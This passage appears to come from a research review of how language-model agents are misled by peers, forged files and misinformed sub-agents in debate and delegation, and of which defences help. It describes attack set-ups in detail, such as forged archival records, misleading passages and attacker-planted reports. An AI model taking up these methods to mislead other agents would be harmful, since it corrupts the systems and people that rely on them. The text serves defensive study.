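S = S₀ × e^(−(H/γ) × L)

Here S₀ is that probability with no peers, H is the difficulty of the task, γ is the model's resilience and L is the total pressure from the peers. The formula describes a steady proportional decline but doesn't independently explain it, because Shehata and Li estimate S from accuracy and also infer rising pressure from falling accuracy.

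The failure resembles the CodeCrash case in which GPT-4o traced a function correctly and then followed a false comment. A certificate template might help in both cases by exposing an answer that doesn't follow from the derivation, but it wouldn't help here if the peers had already influenced the derivation.

### Which interventions asked for premises

Most of the remedies tested with scripted peers are generic, and none uses the certificate template.

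| Study | Intervention | What the model writes | Explicit premises? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues | Chain-of-thought | A short rationale before each answer | No |
| Qu and colleagues | Reflection | An answer and a confidence score | No |
| Hussain and Nielbo | Five interventions without reasoning | A letter or a short factual answer | No |
| Hussain and Nielbo | Reasoning | Up to 2,048 tokens of free-form reasoning | No |
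| Soffer and colleagues | Chain-of-thought | An answer with an explanation | No |
| Hu | Advance commitment | What would justify changing its answer | Partly |
| Zhou and colleagues | Peer profiles | How reliable each peer has been | Partly, about the peers |

Hu's advance commitment comes closest to a premise about the question. The model states beforehand what would justify changing its answer, and another model later judges whether a revision met that condition. In a preliminary test with Qwen2.5-7B, the judge flagged about 28 of 76 harmful revisions (37%). The model changed its answer about as often with the commitment (29.1% of the time) as without it (31.4%), so the commitment helped identify some harmful revisions but didn't prevent them. Hu doesn't report how many beneficial revisions were flagged, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. The judge came from the same model family, and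 no person checked its decisions.

The last row of the table combines a structured prompt with training. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) began by showing that ordinary training can make conformity worse. They trained small models on questions that came with answers from two peers, one always right and one always wrong, along with the peers' answers to five earlier questions. The reward depended only on whether the model's final answer was correct.

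After this training, Qwen2.5-3B answered 73.0% of mathematics questions correctly when it saw the peers' answers without their reasoning. When both peers were wrong, it answered 5.4% correctly. The same model trained without peers reached 64.9%, so training with peers had apparently taught the model to rely on their answers instead of solving the problems. The percentages are consistent with a test set of only 37 or 74 questions, but a fall this large is very unlikely to be chance.

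Their alternative has two stages. The model first sees only the peers' past answers and writes a profile of how reliable each peer has been. It then receives the new question, the peers' new answers and the profile it wrote, but no longer sees the history. When the peers gave answers without reasons, the method raised accuracy on coding questions even before training, from 50.0% to 75.7% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 37.8% to 63.5% for Llama 3.2-3B. In one version of the training, the model also earns a reward for naming the reliable peer. Zhou and colleagues report that a trained Qwen3 model with four billion parameters then outperformed one with 30 billion that had no access to the history.

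A profile is a written premise that the model can base on evidence, because it can see the peers' past answers. It gives the model a reason to prefer one peer when it cannot solve the question itself. But in the basic set-up the reliable peer is always right, so the model only has to find that peer to answer correctly. If a usually reliable peer makes a mistake, the profile will point the model towards the wrong answer, and the model can only catch the mistake by checking the answer against the question.

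## Several agents exchanging messages

Scripted peers only give their answers, whereas agents in a working multi-agent system also reply to each other, divide up the work and pass on their conclusions. A false premise therefore has more ways to spread, but also more chances to be challenged. No published study appears to have given a group of agents the certificate template, or any other form that combines premises, traces and a derived conclusion, so nobody knows whether it would help there. The template's gains on code come from single agents, and the evidence from groups is indirect.

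The closest match is the Grounded Debate Protocol in *The Consistency Illusion* (2026), designed with clinical questions in mind. Each agent first writes its claims and gives a ground for each. In the debate, it must agree with, disagree with or extend a specific claim by another agent, and it must give a ground for any disagreement. An agent may change its answer only if it sees a more compelling ground or finds a factual error in its own reasoning. The protocol is a response to free-form debates in which agents agreed on an answer without agreeing on the reasons. It doesn't require traces, though, and an agent that has read a false passage can offer that passage as a ground, which gives the others a reason to follow that agent.

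### One agent with a false passage

Becker and colleagues studied groups in which some agents have read something false but none tries to deceive the others. They used 1,142 questions about common sense, morality and general facts, and had a Llama model write passages that point to a wrong answer. They first gave single agents several kinds of extra text to find out which property of a false passage makes it harmful.

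| Extra text | Change in a single agent's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Filler with no content | At most 6 points |
| True but irrelevant | At most 6 points |
| False but irrelevant | At most 6 points, apart from one loss of 19 |
| True and relevant | Rises |
| False and relevant | Falls by 12 to 43 points |

Extra length and distraction therefore explain little of the damage. Style didn't matter much either. Rewriting the false fact as a rumor, a hoax or propaganda never changed the odds of an error by more than a third.

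In the debates, three copies of the same model discussed each question, and one, two or all three had read the false passage. The group then either voted or took the last speaker's answer, a method Becker and colleagues call consensus. The debates used only passages that two other models had judged misleading. These passages are unusually effective, lowering single agents' scores on the moral questions by 57 to 81 points, compared with 27 to 43 for the full set.

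With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than a simple vote among three separate samples, one of which had read the misleading passage. On the moral questions, debate scored 7 to 12 points lower than voting. In a debate, the misinformed agent can persuade one of the two peers that would otherwise outvote it.

With two or three misinformed agents, debate did better than the simple vote, by up to 24 points when it ended in a vote and 29 when it ended in consensus. Two of the three models made most of these gains. The third, Llama 3.3, improved in only some of the tests and lost 7 points on the common-sense questions. Even where discussion helped, it recovered only part of the loss. When all three agents had read the passage, the group scored 16 to 45 points lower than a single agent that had not read it.

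### Why the false answer spreads

To see how answers spread, Becker and colleagues calculated an adoption rate, which is how often an uninformed agent that disagreed with another agent at one turn held the other agent's answer at the next. They calculated it separately for disagreements with the misinformed agent and with other uninformed agents.

When agents disagreed, the misinformed agent was less persuasive than an uninformed one, at least between the first and second turns, partly because an uninformed agent who disagrees usually has the right answer. But the misinformed agent disagreed with a given peer 50% to 93% of the time, compared with 7% to 39% between uninformed agents.

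A less persuasive agent can still win more converts if it disagrees with its peers more often. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the misinformed agent disagrees with a peer in 80 of 100 debates and wins the peer over in 25% of those, gaining 20 converts. An uninformed agent disagrees in only 20 debates and wins the peer over in 40% of those, gaining eight. The measured totals were 0.17 to 0.53 switches per debate towards the misinformed agent and 0.03 to 0.15 towards an uninformed one.

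Peers adopted the misinformed agent's answer more often when it spoke last (24% to 62% of disagreements) than when it spoke first (at most 17%).

True information also spread between agents, often better than false information. On the common-sense questions, giving a true passage to one agent produced 48% to 81% of the gain from giving it to all three. Giving a false passage to one agent produced only 25% to 28% of the loss from giving it to all three. The agents were therefore not simply following whoever disagreed. A remedy that makes them ignore one another would also block true information.

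*Multi-Agent Debate with Memory Masking* (2026) tries to block only the harmful messages. It reports that wrong messages from one round can mislead agents that had reasoned correctly, and that hiding suspect messages before the next round improves the results. It is hard to know which messages to hide, and the same problem limited filters on harmful revisions in the experiments with scripted peers.

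### A list of claims and a one-sentence warning

One remedy that Becker and colleagues tried resembles a premise list. After the discussion, a separate verifier listed every factual claim that the question did not support and marked each as plausible or not. The agents received this list before they voted. In groups with one misinformed agent, the list changed 2% to 25% of the final answers but never raised accuracy. For two of the models, it lowered accuracy on the moral questions by 7 and 8 points.

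Becker and colleagues attribute the list's failure to its timing, because the agents had already stated their solutions when it came. Its contents may also have contributed. The verifier had to list claims that did not come from the question, which included true background knowledge as well as false claims. Answering a common-sense question takes a good deal of background knowledge, so a claim's presence on the list is weak evidence that it is false.

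The other remedy was a sentence in every agent's instructions that warned that any extra information might be wrong and told the agents to check it against their own knowledge and the task. When all three agents had read the false passage, the warning raised accuracy in eight of the nine combinations of model and task, by up to 18 points under voting. When only one agent had read it, the warning added 6 to 10 points in the cases where the other two did not already decide the vote.

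The warning did not lower scores by a statistically significant amount when the passage was true or absent. The changes ranged from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 3, but with 98 to 148 questions per task, a real loss of a few points could have gone undetected. The warning did better than the list, but it was in place from the start of the debate, so its advantage may come from its timing, its content or both. A premise list that agents fill in before they speak remains untested.

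### A strong agent that relies on a weaker reader

Every agent in these debates could read the question, but an agent that delegates work may see only a report from the agent that did it. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, tested this situation in Claude Code and Codex, two coding products in which a main agent can hand work to sub-agents.

Wang and Mannby wrote 180 fictional facts, such as who designed a certain machine, so that no model could answer from memory. Each fact had a genuine record in a folder of files, and they added one or more forged records that contradicted it. Every forgery in the table below had two signs that a careful reader could notice. It was older than the record it supposedly corrected, and it lacked a catalogue line that all the genuine records had. A run counted as a harmful revision if the system answered correctly from the clean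 folder but gave the forged answer from the altered one.

The table gives harmful revisions out of 180. In Claude Code, the main agent was Claude Opus 5 and the weaker one Claude Haiku 4.5. In Codex, they were GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra.

| Product and forgery | Main agent reads the files | Weaker agent reads them | Main agent delegates to the weaker one | Main agent delegates to its equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
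| Claude Code, archivist's note | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, five forged documents | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Codex, archivist's note | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |
| Claude Code, correction notice | 31 | not run | 128 | not run |
| Codex, five forged documents | 99 | not run | 122 | not run |
| Codex, correction notice | 172 | not run | 180 | not run |

The first three rows show the failure that appeared only when agents worked together. A main agent that almost always caught the forgery when it did the reading itself accepted it when a weaker agent did the reading. Delegating did almost no harm when the other agent was equally strong or when the folder was clean, so delegation alone was not the cause.

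The other rows limit the claim. Wang and Mannby stress that the main agents made only two harmful revisions in 1,080 runs when they read the files themselves, but that count covers only forgeries they could detect. The correction notice fooled Codex's main agent in 172 of 180 runs without any delegation. The title also overstates the result, because with five forged documents the system in Claude Code failed 75 times, fewer than the 136 times its weaker agent failed alone.

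Wang and Mannby define a live exchange as one in which separate agents respond to each other's latest output, and they use static and replayed messages as controls. One control suggests that misleading a model doesn't require a conversation. Models adopted the claim in a forged report 85% of the time when the report arrived as a sub-agent's result and 46% of the time when the same words arrived as a message from a peer, so the difference came from how the report reached the model.

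The experiments did not vary how the agents reasoned, and no agent had to list premises or write a trace. A smaller test did vary how agents checked the evidence. The undefended system failed in 15 of 40 runs. Requiring the sub-agent to quote the original record reduced this to three, and warning that the files might be unreliable reduced it to one, though the difference between three and one could easily be chance. There were no failures when the main agent had to read the record itself. As in the debates, a plain warning did at least as well as a more structured remedy.

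Agents may be harder to mislead when they work with code. When Wang and Mannby planted forgeries in a code repository, where an agent can check a claim with a quick search, the attack failed.

### Disagreement that has to cite the code

Other studies report gains when groups of agents are given more structure, although none of these studies planted false information. In *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026), one agent wrote code, a second reviewed it and a third criticized the review. The first agent changed the code only after the other two had agreed on a review. All the agents were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

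This arrangement solved 87% of 105 programming problems, compared with 77% for one agent with no review. On the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified, it solved 75.2%, compared with 71.6%. By the rough formula used for the template's results, the 95% intervals are about 0 to 20 points for the first gain and −2 to 9 points for the second. On SWE-bench Verified, the group used about four and a half times as many tokens, and Qiu and Gill did not test a single agent with the same token budget.

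The more useful finding in their study is a failure on a third benchmark, which compares a system's comments on 100 proposed code changes with those of human reviewers. The pair did worse on it than one reviewer alone. In one case of what Qiu and Gill call false consensus, the critic raised a real concern, the reviewer dismissed it without citing any code, and the critic gave in.

They then changed only the prompts. A critic that disagrees must either cite code that contradicts the review or mark its objection as a concern. The reviewer must answer a concern by citing code that confirms or refutes the bug. The benchmark's score, from 0 to 1, combines how many human comments the system matches with how many of its own comments match a human one.

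| Review method | Score |
|---|---|
| Reviewer and critic, original prompts | 0.457 |
| One reviewer | 0.495 |
| Three reviewers and a fourth agent that combines their reviews | 0.501 |
| Two independent reviewers | 0.503 |
| Reviewer and critic, disagreements tied to code | 0.533 |

This is the best evidence so far that a premise-like requirement can improve an exchange between agents, because the number of agents and the way they communicate stayed the same. But it comes from only one benchmark, Qiu and Gill wrote the new prompts after studying failures on that benchmark, and they report no interval for the gain. A critic that agrees also doesn't have to cite anything, so if both agents believe the same false comment, neither will raise an objection that triggers the rule.

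More discussion can also create a false premise. In one SWE-bench task, the reviewer agent asked what would happen if a user called a function separately, and the critic did not dismiss the question. The author agent then made changes beyond those requested in the issue, and the patch failed its tests. A single agent solved the same task with a shorter patch.

### Weighing rival answers

In *AgentCDM*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues apply the structure to the final decision. Several agents answer a question independently, then a decision agent follows a procedure based on the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a method developed for intelligence analysts. The decision agent lists the possible answers, collects the evidence, and marks each item as consistent with, inconsistent with or irrelevant to each answer. It prefers the answer with the least evidence against it, tries to refute that answer,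 and then explains its choice.

The fairest comparison uses the same model as the decision agent with and without this prompt. Averaging the published scores of the five models gives these results:

| Question set | Plain request for a decision | Structured prompt | Change, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 68.9% | 72.8% | +3.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | 79.9% | 82.9% | +3.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 48.6% | 48.0% | −0.6 |

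The strongest model, GPT-4, gained half a point on the science questions of ARC-Challenge but lost 1.9 points on MMLU. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it fell from 71.2% to 64.2%, below the 69.0% it scored on its own. A procedure that helps a weak model organize its reasoning may hinder a stronger one.

Zhao and colleagues obtained much larger gains by training a decision agent in two stages, first with the full procedure and then with less and less of it. After the first stage alone, the model scored 3 to 5 points below an ordinary prompt, so following the procedure rigidly hurt performance here too. They assume that all the agents are cooperative. The procedure also takes its evidence only from the agents' answers and the model's own knowledge, so a false claim shared by several agents would enter the table as evidence.

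### A critic and a weak judge

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) uses a simpler structure. A stronger model answers a programming or logic problem, and a weaker model judges whether the answer is correct. The judge sees either the stronger model's defense of its answer alone or a debate in which a second copy of the stronger model also assesses the answer. The score averages the judge's performance on correct and incorrect answers.

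The critic raised this score by 14 to 16 points in three of the five pairs of models and made no significant difference in the other two. Elasky and colleagues describe this as a capability threshold for the judge. Skill at solving the problems can't fully explain the difference, because one successful judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved only 13% of the logic problems on its own. In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims.

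One programming problem asks for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total s. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, which occurs when all the other nodes are children of the root. The proposed program checked only whether s was less than n. The judge accepted it after retracing the supplied examples. When the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge worked it out again and tried n = 3 and s = 3. The minimum for n = 3 is 5, so no such tree exists, but the program's check would not reject this case. The judge then rejected the program.

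In one unsuccessful pair, the critic correctly objected that a program failed when n = 0. The judge drew up a table of checks, invented a special case for n = 0 that was not in the code, and dismissed the objection. When this judge reached a correct verdict, it had checked the answer 82% of the time if it heard only from the author, but 31% of the time in a debate. A form with a "verified" field would not have helped, since the judge could have entered the invented check.

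Later rounds added almost nothing. In the successful pairs, judges who saw only the critic's first message reached the same verdict as those who saw the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. Elasky and colleagues also found that encouraging the judge to be skeptical, as their original prompt did, made it reject many more correct answers without making its approvals much more reliable.

### What discussion can add

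The finding that later rounds add little fits a general argument about information. If one agent reads a comment saying that a list is sorted, and nine others repeat the claim, the group still has one comment as evidence. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, state this mathematically. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything that a single agent could read, and M the messages that a group produces from C. Then

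I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The proof is short. Anyone who has C could write the same messages and then decide in the same way as a reader of those messages. The best possible decision based on C is therefore at least as good as the best one based on M.

The argument holds only if the messages come from C alone. An agent that opens another file or runs a test adds new evidence. In Becker and colleagues' debates, a message from an agent with a true passage gave the other two agents new evidence but added nothing to what the group as a whole had read.

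A stronger reply is that the inequality concerns an ideal reader who draws every conclusion that C allows, and real models don't do this. The yarn problem described earlier contradicts itself from the start, but a model that never calculates a quarter of the skein can't detect the contradiction. If another agent does the division and writes that the result is 91 yards, not 182, its message adds no information in the formal sense but may change the model's answer.

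Elasky and colleagues' results support this reply. The judge and the critic saw the same problem and the same program, so the critic contributed only by finding a flaw. In three pairs, this added at least 14 points. Becker and colleagues' fully misinformed groups also often recovered some accuracy through discussion, without any new source.

Computation can expose a falsehood only if the falsehood conflicts with something the agents can read or already know. In a simulation by Wang and Mannby, an attacker misled a worker, which then reported its conclusion to another agent that saw neither the source nor the attack. Five models played this receiving agent, and they repeated the error in 751 of 757 cases. The report contained no contradiction and the facts were fictional, so even a perfect derivation would have led to the wrong answer. When the receiving agent could see the source, it made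 no errors in 780 cases.

### Equal budgets and corrupted text

Tran and Kiela also compared single agents with five kinds of group on questions that require several facts in sequence. They gave both the same limit on reasoning tokens, because groups often do better just because they write more. The percentages below are averages across four models and two sets of questions. In the sequential group, a planner divides the question into steps, workers carry out the steps in order, and another agent combines the results.

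| Limit on reasoning tokens | Single agent | Sequential group | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

The single agent did at least as well as the groups at every limit except the lowest, 100 tokens, which was too few for useful reasoning. At higher limits, debate did almost as well as the single agent.

Tran and Kiela also gave the single agent a structured prompt that told it to identify ambiguities, propose interpretations and choose one before answering. This often helped the Gemini models on the harder set of questions, but not the open-weight models. With 1,000 tokens, average accuracy with the structured prompt was 39.7%, two percentage points lower than without it.

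According to the argument, groups may catch up when a single agent can't make good use of its input, so Tran and Kiela damaged the text in four ways. They used one model, Qwen3-30B, on one set of questions, with a limit of 1,000 tokens. The single agent did better when they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, but the sequential group did better at 70%. Masking tokens produced the same reversal. When they deleted tokens, the single agent kept a small lead even at the highest level of damage, and when they added irrelevant sentences, it stayed ahead throughout.

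This result does not show that structured groups resist misinformation, because a text with 70% random tokens is visibly broken, whereas a false comment or passage reads normally. In addition, the group's advantage came from dividing the work into steps, and no agent had to list or check premises.

### When the answer survives and the reasons do not

Agents can keep giving correct answers while their reasoning gets worse. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Shin (2026) applies the same inequality to successive rounds of debate. If each round depends only on the previous one, the messages can't gain information about the original evidence and may lose some. This limit doesn't apply to agents that can reread the evidence in every round.

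Shin split each response into separate claims and checked them against the evidence provided to produce a support score. The main tests used 300 scientific claims. In one form of debate, the agents kept 88% of the accuracy of a model working without debate, but their support score fell by 43%. A protocol in which agents question one another about the evidence recovered 98% of the original support score.

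These results fit the worry that agents can agree on an answer for bad reasons. But the inequality doesn't predict how far the support score falls, because the score doesn't measure mutual information. In debates that ended in a majority vote, the score dropped to 1.7% of its original level. Part of that drop may occur only because a vote produces an answer with few reasons attached. Human raters can't settle the matter, since Shin found that their judgments of the same responses agreed barely more than expected by chance.

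### How a premise loses its source

A premise can also lose its source gradually, without any agent making an obvious mistake. Suppose several agents work on the function `largest`, whose comment falsely says that its list is sorted. The claim might change as follows:

1. The first agent notes that a comment on line 2 describes the list as sorted, and that it hasn't checked where the lists come from.
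2. Its report to the second agent says that the list is sorted, according to line 2.
3. The second agent enters "the list is sorted" as a premise and cites the first agent's report.
4. A third agent checks whether the conclusion follows from the premises, and finds that it does.

By the third step, the doubt is gone and the citation points to another agent. The third agent does its job correctly and still approves a false conclusion. This example is hypothetical, and researchers have measured only parts of such a chain.

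| Part of the chain | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A report leaves out signs that the source is doubtful | Measured. In Claude Code, the weaker agent's reports mentioned the forgery's missing provenance in 96 of 180 runs with five forged documents, and in 55 of 180 with the archivist's note |
| The next agent is more likely to accept the claim as a result | An association in one of two tests |
| An agent that sees only the report repeats its error | Measured in a simulation, in 751 of 757 cases |
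| A report gains trust because it comes from a sub-agent | Measured, 85% against 46% for the same words from a peer |
| A claim gains trust because it appears in a premise list | Not measured |

The evidence for the second row is the weakest of any row with data. With five forged documents, the main agent gave the forged answer in 54 of the 84 runs where the report left out the doubt, and in 21 of the 96 where the report included it. With the archivist's note, the figures were 16 of 125 and 4 of 55, a difference that could be due to chance. Wang and Mannby did not control what the reports included, so reports that included the doubt may also have been better in other ways. Even with the doubt included, the main agent failed more often than when it read the five documents itself, which it did with only one failure in 180 runs.

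Keeping the reasons attached to a claim can help a capable model judge it. In another of their experiments, models had to judge a false claim from a supposed expert without seeing the source. GPT-5.5 accepted the claim for 20 of 180 facts when it came alone, and for none when it came with its supporting rationale. The rationale cut Claude Haiku 4.5's acceptances from 168 to 112, but GPT-4o mini accepted almost every claim either way. Showing the source worked far better. With it, 12 of the 13 models made no harmful revisions even against the strongest attack.

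Groups can also lose a correct answer before giving their final one. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, Tran and Kiela found 124 questions that the single agent answered correctly and the sequential group did not. In 23 of them, the right answer appeared in the group's reasoning but not in its final answer. The single agent made the same error in nine of the 72 questions that only the group got right.

Most systems don't record enough to trace such losses. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how agent systems log their work, found few formats that store reasoning steps, retrieved evidence, messages between agents and intermediate claims together. A certificate template could supply part of that record if it listed each premise's original source and who had checked it. But entering an unchecked comment as a premise could also make it look official.

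Wang and Mannby's folder of forged records would be a good way to test which effect is stronger. The weaker agent could return either an ordinary report or a form listing each premise, its source file, the file's date and any check performed. Counting how often the main agent accepts the forgery and how often it rejects a genuine correction would measure both protection and false alarms. The experiment would also need a group that receives only the one-sentence warning, since that warning has so far worked at least as well as anything more elaborate.
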